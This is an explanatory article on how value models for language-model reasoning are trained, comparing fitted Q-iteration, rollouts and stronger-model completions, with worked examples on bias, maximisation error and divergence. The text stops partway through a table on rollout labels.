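# Estimating the value of partial reasoning in language models with fitted Q-iteration, rollouts and stronger-model completions

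## What does it mean to value a partial solution?

A large language model usually solves a mathematics or programming problem by writing out a series of steps and then an answer. The value of a partial solution is the probability that the model will reach a correct answer if it continues from that point. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose a series of actions when the reward may come only after the last one. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) calls this probability the "potential". CoT stands for chain of thought, the text a model writes before its answer.

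Developers use value estimates to steer a search towards the more promising of several unfinished solutions and to rerank finished ones. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) surveys both uses. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also describes their use in training, where a process reward model gives feedback by scoring each step of a solution, not just its final answer.

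The true value of a prefix, meaning the question plus the steps written so far, can't be calculated exactly because the model could continue in too many ways to list. Developers therefore train a value model, a network that predicts the value from the text without further sampling. Training requires labels, which are numbers assigned to steps as targets for the predictions. *Q* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024), a paper on planning with language models, compares three ways of making labels. Fitted Q-iteration computes a step's label from the value model's current estimates for the possible next steps, retrains the model on the new labels, and repeats. With rollouts, the base model, whose steps are being scored, finishes the solution many times from the given step, and the label summarises the results. In the third method, a stronger language model finishes the solution, and the label records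 whether its answer was correct. With all three methods, training minimises the average squared difference between prediction and label, so the value model learns any systematic error in the labels.

### Reasoning as a decision process

A Markov decision process is a standard mathematical description of a task that involves a series of choices. It consists of states, actions, a rule for moving from one state to the next, and a reward. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to what follows. Written reasoning meets this condition because the state is the entire text so far.

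Wang and colleagues write $q$ for the question and $a_1, \dots, a_T$ for the steps of a solution. The state before step $t$ is the prefix $s_t = [q; a_1; \dots; a_{t-1}]$, so the first state is the bare question. The action is the next step, $a_t$. The transition is concatenation: appending $a_t$ to $s_t$ gives $s_{t+1}$. The reward depends only on how the solution ends:

$$R(s_t, a_t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_t \text{ is the last step and the final answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

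A solution to a mathematics problem is correct if its final answer matches the known one, and a solution to a programming problem is correct if the code passes all the tests. Steps before the last receive no reward, however good they are, so their value has to be estimated separately.

Researchers choose how much text counts as a step. Wang and colleagues used one line for mathematics and 24 tokens for code (a token is a word or fragment of a word, the unit in which a model produces text). Their solutions averaged 4.5 steps on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 11 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Other researchers treat every token as an action. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, present this as the usual way to describe language-model training, while *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026)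 uses lines or fixed blocks of tokens. The definitions below hold whether a step is one token or many. Larger steps leave fewer values to estimate, but those values don't show where inside a step an error occurred.

The policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the probability that the model writes step $a$ after prefix $s$. The probability of a complete solution is the product of these probabilities over its steps. The policy also depends on the sampling settings. Raising the temperature makes the same network's output more random, which produces a different policy and can change the value of a prefix.

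Decision processes often include a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards more the later they come. Yang and colleagues note that researchers working on language models commonly set it to 1, since every solution has a finite length. A correct answer after forty steps then counts as much as one after four, and the factor drops out of the equations.

### Value, Q-value and advantage

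The value of a prefix under a policy is the expected final reward when the policy writes everything that remains:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{final reward} \mid s]$$

Because the reward is either 0 or 1, this expectation is simply the probability of success. The Q-value, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected final reward after taking step $a$ from prefix $s$ and following the policy from then on. For any step but the last it equals the value of the longer prefix that the step creates. The advantage is the difference between the two:

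$$\text{Adv}^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

It measures how much a step changes the chance of success, compared with what the policy would achieve on average from the same place.

A small invented example gives these definitions some numbers. Suppose that from one prefix there are two candidate steps, A and B, and that one more step after either of them ends the solution. The base model finishes correctly with probability 0.30 after A and 0.10 after B. Two stronger models, X and Y, could also finish the solution, with these chances of success:

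| Model that writes the final step | After A | After B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Strong model X | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Strong model Y | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Under the base model, the Q-values of A and B are 0.30 and 0.10. If the base model is equally likely to pick A or B, the value of the prefix is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20. The advantage of A is then 0.30 − 0.20 = +0.10, and the advantage of B is 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10.

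Unlike the Q-values, the advantages depend on how often the model picks each step. If the base model picked A nine times in ten, the prefix value would be 0.28. The advantage of A would then fall to +0.02, even though its Q-value had not changed, and the advantage of B would be −0.18.

All three rows of the table are exact Q-values for the same two pieces of text. They differ because a Q-value depends on both the step and the policy that continues from it. *$V_0$* (2026) gives a real example in which models with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters begin a problem about complex numbers with correct, mathematically identical text. The smaller model then makes errors while minimising a trigonometric function and gets the wrong answer. A value model that receives only the text may score the two openings alike. One example cannot show how often this matters, but the definition of value implies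 that it can happen.

The advantage is always zero when averaged over the steps that a policy might take. In the example, half of +0.10 and half of −0.10 cancel. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* proves, however, that among solutions that end correctly, the probability of success rises on average from one step to the next. Three quarters of the base model's correct solutions in the example pass through A, so their average value after the step is 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.25, up from 0.20. The average for failed solutions falls to about 0.19. Correct solutions alone therefore make a typical step look more helpful than it is.

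Most steps barely change the chance of success. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) estimated advantages on part of the MATH dataset by comparing the chance of success before and after each step, and found that most were at or near zero. In one solution they show, a single step matters, and every continuation succeeds once the model has written it. Labels therefore have to distinguish a few important steps from many that hardly change the outcome, and small errors can hide the difference.

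### The two Bellman equations

Values at neighbouring points of a solution constrain one another. The Bellman expectation equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, expresses this for a fixed policy:

$$Q^\pi(s_t, a_t) = R(s_t, a_t) + \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s_{t+1})\, Q^\pi(s_{t+1}, a')$$

The Q-value of a step is its immediate reward plus the average Q-value of the steps that may follow, weighted by how likely the policy is to write each one. Nothing follows a final step, so its Q-value is just its reward. In the example, the base model's possible final steps after A have Q-values of 1 (right answer) or 0 (wrong answer). The right ones have a combined probability of 0.30, so the weighted average is 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0 = 0.30.

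The optimal Q-value, $Q^*$, is the Q-value when every later step is as good as possible. It satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, which has a maximum where the other has an average:

$$Q^*(s_t, a_t) = R(s_t, a_t) + \max_{a'} Q^*(s_{t+1}, a')$$

The second term is again zero after a final step. Computing a step's value from its successors' values, with either equation, is called a Bellman backup.

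With a maximum in place of the average, and when the reward is 0 or 1 and transitions involve no chance, the optimal Q-value is 1 if at least one continuation reaches a correct answer and 0 if none does. A and B in the example both have an optimal Q-value of 1, because the base model sometimes finishes correctly after each, so the 0.20 difference between them disappears. Nobody can take a maximum over every possible line of text, so Wang and colleagues consider only a short list of likely next steps from the base model. Their labels estimate the optimal Q-value using only those steps.

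Ordinary Q-values still contain information about optimal ones. In *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) prove this for a policy that chooses every next token uniformly at random. The policy almost never solves anything, yet always taking the action with the highest Q-value under that policy is optimal. An action's Q-value is above zero exactly when at least one correct ending can follow it. So as long as the prefix can still lead to a correct answer, taking the action with the highest Q-value avoids a dead end. The same reasoning covers any policy that gives every possible step some probability. It does require exact Q-values, because ten failed completions cannot distinguish a dead end from a step that leads to success once in a thousand attempts.

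### How text differs from games

Much of reinforcement learning developed around video games, board games and robots. He et al. contrast reasoning tasks with Atari games to show how much simpler the structure of text is. An Atari game may respond to a move partly at random, and play can return to an earlier situation. In text, appending a step to a prefix always gives the same longer prefix, so an earlier prefix never recurs. Yang et al. point out that all the randomness comes from the policy.

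Each prefix also has exactly one parent, the text without its last step, so the possible solutions to a problem form a tree. A chess position, by contrast, can arise from several orders of moves, and whatever a player learns about it applies to all of them. Two solutions that reach the equation *x* = 4 by different algebra remain different prefixes however they continue, and completions sampled from one add nothing to a simple average for the other. Giving up the exact tree allows some pooling. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) grouped prefixes that contained the same numbers and averaged the results of all solutions in each group. On mathematics problems, the mean absolute error of the estimated values was 0.136, compared with 0.164 when every prefix of a problem received the same average. On science questions, where such numbers are rare, grouping did not reduce the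 error (0.217 against 0.215). The reference values came from only 20 completions per prefix, so part of each error is due to noise in those values.

The most important feature in practice is that a language model can restart from any prefix. Researchers can feed the text back in and have the model continue it as many times as they like. Kazemnejad and colleagues observe that this is rare in typical reinforcement-learning settings; Gym, a standard library of test environments, allows a reset only to the starting state. Go and chess are exceptions, since a program can set up any position on the board. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) notes that much of the theory also assumes each attempt must begin from an initial state. Without restarts, estimating the value of a particular prefix would mean waiting for the model to write it again by chance, which might never happen for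 a long text.

### Bias and variance

An estimate of a value can be wrong because of bias or variance. Bias is the difference between the estimate's average over many repetitions and the true value. Variance measures how widely the individual estimates scatter around that average.

The simplest estimate is the share of $K$ completions sampled from the policy that succeed. Chen and colleagues define their reference values this way. The estimate is unbiased for any $K$, and its variance is $p(1-p)/K$, where $p$ is the true probability of success. With ten completions after each step in the example, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 0.14 for A and 0.09 for B. The estimated difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.17, nearly as large as the true difference of 0.20, so B will quite often look as good as A or better. With a thousand completions after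 each step, the standard deviation of the difference would fall to 0.017.

An estimator that returned 0.20 for both steps would have no variance, but its bias would be −0.10 at A and +0.10 at B, making it useless for choosing between them. Chen and colleagues found a similar problem in practice with critics, the value models used during policy training, which can come close to returning one average for a whole problem.

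Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes the generally high variance of sampled returns to the many random rewards and random transitions they combine. Text has a single reward and no random transitions, so the policy's own choices are the only source of variance, which is at most 0.25 for one completion. Bootstrapping, which uses a model's own earlier estimates as training targets, avoids sampling each solution to its end, but errors in those estimates enter the new targets.

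Whether an estimate is biased also depends on the quantity it is meant to estimate. Model X succeeds after step A with probability 0.95, which is 0.65 above the base model's Q-value of 0.30 but only 0.05 below the optimal Q-value of 1. The base model's own success rate equals its Q-value but is 0.70 below the optimal Q-value.

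## How does fitted Q-iteration estimate the value of a step?

Fitted Q-iteration labels the last step of a solution directly from the reward. It labels each earlier step using the value model's own estimates for the steps that could follow it, which is called bootstrapping.

Fitted Q-iteration is older than large language models. Kang and Jang (2025), in *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization*, credit it to Ernst and colleagues (2005), while Wang and colleagues cite a 2005 paper by Riedmiller on a version that uses a neural network. The method builds on value iteration, which keeps a table of values and repeatedly applies a Bellman backup to every entry until the values stop changing. No table can hold every possible prefix of a solution, so fitted Q-iteration replaces the table with a function that is fitted to some prefixes and predicts values for the rest.

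### How the labels are built

In the version that Wang and colleagues describe for language models, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The base model writes several solutions to each training problem, and a program checks the final answers.
2. The last step of each solution gets its reward, 1 or 0, as the label.
3. For each earlier step, the base model proposes *K* possible next steps and the value model from the previous round scores them. The highest score, multiplied by the discount factor, becomes the label.
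4. A new value model trains on all the labels by minimising the squared error.
5. The labelling and training repeat for *L* rounds, and the last value model is the one that developers use.

In symbols, the label in round $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}_\ell(s_t, a_t) = \begin{cases} R(s_t, a_t) & \text{if } t = T \\ R(s_t, a_t) + \gamma \max_{a' \in C_K(s_{t+1})} \hat{Q}_{\ell-1}(s_{t+1}, a') & \text{if } t < T \end{cases}$$

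where $C_K(s_{t+1})$ is the list of $K$ candidate next steps, $\hat{Q}_{\ell-1}$ is the value model from the previous round and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The reward in the second line is always zero. The base model stays fixed throughout. It has to write each candidate step but not continue it to an answer, so a label takes less new text than it would with rollouts.

The value model predicts every candidate's score, even when the candidate ends the solution. A program could check such a candidate against the known answer, but the formula uses the value model's prediction instead. The only real rewards used are therefore those of the solutions sampled at the start.

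The running example shows how the reward affects the values of earlier steps. Suppose step C leads to the prefix from which the base model chooses A or B, the first value model returns 0 for everything, and each new value model learns the average label for every step perfectly. There is no discounting, and the base model proposes six candidates at each point, the number Wang and colleagues used in their search.

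| Round | Last steps | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 or 0 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 or 0 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.88 |

In round 1 the value model learns which last steps are right, but the labels for A and B still come from the empty starting model. In round 2 it can identify a correct last step among the candidates, so A and B get useful labels. C gets one in round 3. The reward moves back one step per round, so an 11-step solution, the average length on MATH, needs 11 rounds for its first step to get a label that reflects the outcome. A network may need fewer rounds if it generalises from a late step in one solution to a similar early step in another.

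The figures 0.88 and 0.47 are the probabilities that at least one of six independently sampled last steps is correct after A and B, respectively. After A, each sample is correct with probability 0.30, so all six are wrong with probability 0.70⁶ ≈ 0.12 and the expected label is about 0.88. After B, the expected label is 1 − 0.90⁶ ≈ 0.47. Each label is either 0 or 1, and the value model learns the averages by training on many labels. C gets 0.88 because its six candidates almost always include A, although the base model would solve the problem from C only 20% of the time.

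These labels equal neither the base model's Q-values (0.30 and 0.10) nor the optimal Q-values (1 and 1). They also change with the number of candidates:

| Candidates | Expected label for A | Expected label for B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

With one candidate, the maximum is taken over a single value, so the label is an unbiased estimate of the base model's Q-value. With a hundred candidates, the label approaches the optimal Q-value and no longer separates A from B. Six candidates separate them well in this example, but on a harder problem, where the chances were 0.003 and 0.001, the labels would be only about 0.018 and 0.006.

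All of this assumes that the value model scores last steps without error. Wang and colleagues found that rollouts were the most effective and robust source of labels and used them in their experiments, so their reported accuracy gains are not evidence for fitted Q-iteration.

### A mismatch in the discounting

Wang and colleagues present all three kinds of label as estimates of the optimal Q-value, but their formulas discount the reward differently. Fitted Q-iteration multiplies by $\gamma$ at each backup, so a correct answer $T - t$ steps ahead contributes $\gamma^{T-t}$ to the label of step $t$. The formulas for rollouts and for completion by a stronger model weight the reward at step $t'$ by $\gamma^{T-t'}$. The only reward comes at the final step, where $t' = T$, so its weight is $\gamma^0 = 1$ and these labels do not discount it.

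With a discount factor of 0.9 and ten steps still to go, fitted Q-iteration would give a step that is sure to lead to a correct answer a label of 0.35, while rollouts and stronger-model completions would both give it 1. The three methods treat the reward the same way only when the discount factor is 1. The paper's general definition of a Q-value is also undiscounted, so it contradicts the Bellman equation just below it unless the discount factor is 1.

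The choice matters when a program compares prefixes of different lengths. Under the recursive formula, the step that is certain to lead to success with ten steps to go scores 0.35, while a step with an even chance of success and one step to go scores 0.45, so a search would rank the second step higher. Developers who want to favour short solutions may accept this, but the label is no longer a probability of success.

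### Why the maximum overestimates

Because a value model makes errors, taking the highest of several scores tends to select a candidate the model has overestimated. Researchers call this maximisation bias. Suppose that six candidates have the same true value and that the model's errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The mean of the six scores is an unbiased estimate of the true value, but the highest score is too high by about 0.13 on average, because the expected maximum of six draws from a standard normal distribution is about 1.27.

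The next value model learns the inflated label as if it were correct. If it also makes new errors, the next backup adds another 0.13. Starting from a true value of 0.20, with no discounting, the average label would be 0.33 after one backup, 0.83 after five and 1.47 after ten. The last figure is impossible for a probability. A network whose output can't exceed 1 would instead drift towards 1 for good and bad steps alike, and would stop distinguishing between them. A discount factor of 0.9 would limit the accumulated bias after ten backups to about 0.74, but it would also shrink the true value from 0.20 to 0.07.

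This calculation is close to a worst case. If one candidate is much better than the rest, it will usually score highest anyway, and the bias is small. Errors that all six candidates share don't affect which one scores highest, so they add no selection effect, and a network may well make similar errors on similar text. The bias also depends on the target. When a correct ending exists, the optimal Q-value is 1, and an estimate limited to the range from 0 to 1 can't exceed it. Estimates can therefore exceed the optimal value only at dead ends, where a single wrong last step that looks convincing is enough to raise the label above 0.

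Adding candidates strengthens the selection effect. Under the same assumptions, the bias per backup is 0.06 with two candidates and 0.19 with twenty. Using fewer candidates reduces the bias, but the list then misses more of the good next steps.

### Good steps missing from the candidates

The maximum covers only steps that the base model proposes. If the one step that would correct a solution has a 5% chance of appearing in each sample, six samples miss it 74% of the time. The label then falls below the optimal Q-value, and later rounds carry the underestimate back to earlier steps. Overestimation from noise and underestimation from missing candidates may partly cancel in an average over many steps, but they affect different steps, so the ranking of steps can still be wrong.

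A related problem is that the data may rarely contain the steps that the evaluated policy takes, which theorists call poor coverage. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) define a coverage coefficient as the largest ratio between how often the policy takes a step and how often that step appears in the data. Their error bound for a close relative of fitted Q-iteration grows with the square root of this coefficient. Choosing the best candidate at every point can lead to text that the base model would almost never write. For example, a path of ten steps, each with a 10% chance, would appear on average once in ten billion sampled solutions. The value model has to estimate the values along such a path from other text.

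Jiang and Xie also explain why bootstrapping can save data in other settings, using a task with one state and two actions that both lead back to it. The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with length, but they all pass through that one state, so a moderate amount of data is enough to evaluate any policy. Written solutions form a tree, so two solutions that diverge never reach the same state again. Bootstrapping can then save data only if the value model applies what it learns from one prefix to others in a similar position. The advantage of fitted Q-iteration over rollouts therefore depends on how well the model generalises, which is hard to know before training it.

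### Why refitting can diverge

The repeated fitting can fail to converge even without noise or missing candidates. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showing that the estimates can diverge even with infinite data, exact minimisation of the squared error, and a value model that can represent the true values exactly. The result is for the version of the method that evaluates a fixed policy, which uses an average in place of the maximum.

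The missing condition is Bellman completeness. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of all functions that the value model can represent as its parameters vary. For any $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$, let $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$ be the labels that the discounted Bellman expectation equation produces when $f$ supplies the values of the next steps. The set is Bellman complete if $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$ belongs to $\mathcal{F}$ for every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$. In other words, the value model must be able to represent the labels computed from any predictions it can make. Realizability, the weaker condition that the model can represent the true values, is not enough, because the model must also fit labels computed from its earlier, inaccurate predictions.

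A two-step solution is enough to show the failure. Take an invented value model with a single parameter *w* that predicts *w* for the early step and 2*w* for the last step. The solution always fails, so both true values are 0 and the model can represent them with *w* = 0. Suppose that 90% of the training examples are early steps and 10% are last steps. The last step has the label 0. The early step has the label 2*w*, taken from the previous round. The new parameter minimises

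$$0.9\,(w_{\text{new}} - 2w_{\text{old}})^2 + 0.1\,(2w_{\text{new}} - 0)^2$$

and the solution is $w_{\text{new}} \approx 1.38\, w_{\text{old}}$. Each round moves the estimates further from the truth. A starting value of 0.1 grows to about 2.6 after ten rounds. No function in the set fits both labels, and the fit sacrifices the rare last steps to satisfy the common early ones. With equal numbers of early and last steps, the parameter would shrink by 60% per round and the method would converge. There is only one possible next step here, so a maximum would give the same result as an average.

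In Wang and colleagues' procedure, every sampled solution contributes all its steps, which keeps early and late steps balanced. But the labels depend on candidate steps that may not appear in the training data. Errors in the estimated values of those candidates can feed into the labels round after round, with no reward to correct them.

A table with a separate entry for each prefix is always complete. For solutions of at most *T* steps, exact backups on such a table finish after *T* rounds, even without discounting. Neural networks have no comparable guarantee. Jiang and Xie note that a richer set of functions can violate completeness more than a smaller one. In the invented example, the set containing only *w* = 0 is complete, but adding other values of *w* makes it incomplete. A developer therefore can't assume that a larger value model will fix the problem. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey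 of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that reinforcement-learning algorithms have no global convergence guarantees outside tabular settings and can settle on poor policies without any warning sign.

Bellman residual minimisation is an alternative that avoids the sequence of fits. It trains the network directly to reduce the squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation. In most environments, random transitions make the right-hand side noisy, and this noise inflates the squared error. Kang and Jang give the size of the increase as the squared discount factor times the variance of the next state's value. Text has no random transitions, so this variance is zero as long as the maximum is exact, but estimating the maximum from a few sampled candidates brings some of the noise back.

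Even small residuals can leave the values inaccurate, because they add up along a solution. A residual of 0.05 at each of ten steps could put the estimate for the first step off by 0.5. Kang and Jang prove that their training algorithm converges for a smoothed version of the maximum, but only under technical conditions on the shape of the loss. Their result concerns general decision processes with a finite set of actions.

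### Conservative targets

Several methods change the target instead of the fitting procedure. *VerifierQ* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2024) trained a value model for mathematics with two such changes. They are meant to limit overestimates and to avoid sampling candidate steps, since a step of *n* tokens from a vocabulary of size *V* has *Vⁿ* possible versions.

In place of a maximum they used an expectile, a kind of average that gives unequal weight to outcomes above and below it. The expectile at level $\tau$ of a quantity $x$ is the number $v$ that minimises the expected value of

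$$\left|\tau - \mathbf{1}(x < v)\right| (x - v)^2$$

where $\mathbf{1}(x < v)$ is 1 when $x$ is below $v$ and 0 otherwise. At $\tau = 0.5$ the expectile is the ordinary mean, and as $\tau$ approaches 1 it approaches the maximum. For the last steps in the running example, an expectile at level 0.9 is 0.79 after A and 0.50 after B. These figures are close to the expected labels from six candidates, but a network can learn them from steps already in the dataset. The developer can also choose the degree of optimism continuously.

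The second change adds a conservative term to the loss. The standard form of this term lowers the estimates for steps that a target policy would choose and raises them for steps in the dataset, so that unfamiliar text doesn't get a high score just because no training example corrected it. Qi and colleagues made the correction milder by applying a low expectile to the part that lowers estimates and a high expectile to the part that raises them. They also computed targets with a slowly updated copy of the value model, a common way to stabilize this kind of training.

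Their target differs from Wang and colleagues' in another way. Each step has its own reward of 1 or 0, taken from a dataset with automatically generated labels, and the target is half the sum of that reward and the discounted estimate for the next step. Halving keeps the target between 0 and 1, but it also gives an estimate ten steps ahead a weight of less than a thousandth. The result is closer to a weighted average of nearby step rewards than to a probability of final success, and most of the information about the outcome has to come from the step rewards.

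Qi and colleagues tested VerifierQ on a model with 1.1 billion parameters. For each question in the GSM8K test set and a 500-question subset of MATH, a generator wrote 256 answers, and the value model ranked them by their lowest-scoring step. VerifierQ chose correct answers more often than a process reward model trained on the same data with ordinary supervised training. A second round of supervised training made the process reward model worse, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. On GSM8K, VerifierQ also beat versions of Q-learning without the conservative term, one of which did about as well as the process reward model. On MATH, every method did worse than taking the most common answer among the 256. The best expectile level differed between the two datasets.

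The evidence that the method corrects overestimation is weaker. In a case study, Qi and colleagues replaced important tokens in a solution with wrong ones, and VerifierQ generally gave the wrong tokens lower values than the process reward model did. But the process reward model was trained on fixed labels, without any maximum over its own estimates, so maximisation bias can't have caused its errors. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how much bias a maximum would have added or how much of it the conservative term removed.

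### Averages in place of maxima

A simpler remedy is to back up the mean of the next steps' values, because independent errors tend to cancel when averaged. With six equally good candidates and errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean has no bias and a standard deviation of about 0.04. Using the mean also changes what the labels estimate. In the running example, the expected labels become 0.30 and 0.10, which are the base model's Q-values.

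The largest reported difference between the two operators comes from *Gated-BEPO* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a method for training language models that act in an environment. One test used ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks that the model carries out by reading descriptions and issuing text commands. The trained model completed 90.4% of the tasks with mean backups, 65.4% with max backups, and 64.6% with a softmax, which gives more weight to higher values without ignoring the rest. All three figures come from a single training seed, and the reported spread of about one percentage point measures only variation across repeated evaluations.

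A gap of 25 points is unlikely to be due to evaluation noise, but it doesn't carry over directly to written solutions. Yan and colleagues merged identical observations from eight attempts at the same task into one state. A cabinet looks the same whether or not the model is holding the mug that belongs in it, so a merged state can combine a position one command from success with another that is many commands away. Taking the maximum gives the merged state the value of its best position, even when the model is in a worse one. This mistake can't occur in a text tree, because every prefix is distinct.

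Yan and colleagues also used values for a different purpose. They had no learned value model and computed values from the recorded transitions to decide which actions to reinforce. For this, the mean has an advantage unrelated to noise. With mean backups, the differences between the observed actions' values and their state's value sum to zero, so better-than-average actions are reinforced and worse ones are discouraged. With max backups, no action's value can exceed its state's value before later adjustments. The result is therefore good evidence against using maxima in this kind of training, but only indirect evidence about labels for a value model.

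Another of their tests varied the number of rounds of Bellman backups. On WebShop, where the model must find and buy a product that matches a description, the success rate was 71.1% without backups, 73.7% with one round, 71.0% with three and 75.9% with twenty. The starting values were averages of real outcomes, so even zero rounds gave usable estimates. The differences are about as large as the variation between evaluations, but the pattern fits the expectation that stopping the backups partway may give estimates no better than simple averages.

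### Backing up real outcomes

In *QLASS*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) kept the maximum but removed the repeated bootstrapping for agents in WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld, a set of simulated science experiments. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate expert solutions. The model then explored each training task, producing a tree of attempts that branched during the early steps. When an attempt ended with no reward, the program stopped expanding its branch to focus on more promising parts of the tree.

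Each attempt in the tree had a real reward at its end. Working backward from these rewards, the program gave each step its immediate reward plus 0.9 times the highest value among the explored next steps. It then rescaled the values in each tree to run from 0 to 1, and a value model was trained once on the rescaled values. A single backward pass replaces the many rounds of fitted Q-iteration, and the labels don't use any network's estimates. If the environment has no randomness, the best outcome found after a step can't be better than the best one possible, so before rescaling the labels can be too low but not too high. After rescaling, they are relative scores within a task and no longer probabilities.

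Lin and colleagues give two reasons for not using standard deep Q-learning. The number of possible text outputs is practically unlimited, compared with at most 18 actions in an Atari game, and random outputs rarely earn a reward. Rewards that come only at the end of a task also make training unstable.

During testing, the agent sampled two candidate actions at each step and took the one with the higher predicted value. The table gives average rewards on a scale of 0 to 100. The SciWorld and ALFWorld results are for types of tasks that were not used in training.

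| Method | WebShop | SciWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of experts only | 63.1 | 53.0 | 67.2 |
| Best of six attempts | 67.9 | 57.6 | 69.4 |
| ETO, which trains on pairs of better and worse attempts | 67.4 | 65.0 | 72.4 |
| QLASS | 70.3 | 66.4 | 82.8 |

As published, QLASS generates several attempts and uses their true rewards to choose the final one, as does the best-of-six baseline. An agent seldom has access to true rewards outside a benchmark. The comparison at equal search budgets still suggests that the value model leads to better attempts, but the scores overstate what it could achieve without true rewards to choose among them.

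Lin and colleagues also compared ways of labelling the same trees, using the resulting value models to generate new training data for the agent. Labelling with the maximum produced a better agent than averaging the final rewards or copying the outcome to every step. This is the opposite of the ALFWorld result in *Gated-BEPO*. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but QLASS took the maximum over outcomes of distinct histories, so merged states could not distort the maximum, and its value model only had to find good actions. The harm from taking a maximum seems to depend on the errors in the values being compared and on how the result is used.

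### Bootstrapping without rewards

*Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search* (Mendes and Ritter, 2025) keeps the bootstrapping but removes the rewards. Its method, self-taught lookahead, uses a language model with 8 billion parameters as the value model, which writes a short explanation before each score. The label for each state visited during search is the model's highest score for any next state, multiplied by a discount factor. No label comes from a checked outcome, even at the end of a task. The method can therefore help only if the model judges later states better than earlier ones, just as a person may recognise the right product on its page without knowing which search would find it.

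Besides the label, the training text describes the best next action, the state that follows and the model's explanation of that state's score, so the value model learns to write out one step of lookahead before it gives a number. Each round starts from the original language model, whereas classical fitted value iteration continues from the previous round's network. Restarting keeps parameter changes from accumulating across rounds, but errors can still pass from one round to the next through the labels.

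On WebShop, Mendes and Ritter used 50 training tasks, which produced about 1,500 examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo proposed the actions and the value model chose among them. On 500 test tasks, the success rate rose from 26.4% with the untrained value model to 36.6% after one round, compared with 40.6% when GPT-4o was the value model. Average reward rose from 67.7 to 72.8, slightly above the 71.5 with GPT-4o.

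The numerical labels account for only part of this improvement. In a separate comparison, training on the labels alone raised the success rate from 30% to 34% and left the average reward almost unchanged (70.4 against 70.9). Adding the descriptions and explanations raised the success rate to 42% and the average reward to 76.4. Most of the improvement came from the text accompanying the backup, and ordinary fitted Q-iteration does not include such text.

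Further rounds on WebShop brought no gain, which Mendes and Ritter attribute to the difficulty of simulating more than one step ahead in such a complex environment. In the Game of 24, where the model must combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24, they ran four rounds with 25 problems each. Performance on training problems rose through the first three rounds. On harder, unseen problems, it fell before recovering, and eventually matched or exceeded a search that used GPT-4o as the value model. They suggest that the early rounds had too few examples and did not yet reflect the model's more accurate scores for finished calculations. Those scores take several rounds to affect the estimates for opening moves, so a developer who stopped after the first round would have seen only the decline on unseen problems.

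## How do rollouts estimate the value of a step?

Rollouts replace the value model's estimates for later steps with the results of finished solutions. To label a step, a program gives the base model the question and the solution through that step, has it finish the solution several times, and checks each final answer. The label doesn't depend on an earlier value model, so one round of labelling is enough.

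Wang and colleagues sampled complete solutions from the base model at a temperature of 0.9 for mathematics and 0.2 for code. They split each solution into steps and used the same model to generate new completions from every step. Because the policy includes the sampling settings, completions at a temperature of 0.9 measure the success rate at that temperature.

Wang and colleagues also allow Monte Carlo tree search, in which earlier results determine which branches the program extends next. This search can find correct endings more often than the base model would alone, so the share of its completions that succeed may overstate the Q-value. The calculations below assume independent completions.

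### Two labels from the same rollouts

Suppose that $n$ rollouts from a step produce $k$ correct answers. The soft label is the share that succeed, while the hard label records only whether any did:

$$\hat{y}_{\text{soft}} = \frac{k}{n}, \qquad \hat{y}_{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } k \ge 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = 0 \end{cases}$$

Let $q$ be the base model's Q-value for the step, so each rollout succeeds with probability $q$. The soft label is an unbiased estimate of $q$ for any number of rollouts. The hard label is 0 only if all $n$ rollouts fail, which has probability $(1-q)^n$. Its expected value is therefore

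$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{y}_{\text{hard}}] = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

Wang and colleagues use the hard label, which is the highest total reward in the pool of completions. This is 1 if any completion is correct and 0 otherwise. As an estimate of the optimal Q-value, the label can be too low but never too high. A label of 1 is always right, because one success proves that a correct ending exists. But the label can be 0 even when a correct ending exists. For example, B can lead to a correct answer, yet eight rollouts from it all fail 43% of the time.

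The expected hard labels in the running example change quickly with the number of rollouts:

| Rollouts per step | Expected hard label for A | Expected hard label for B | Difference |
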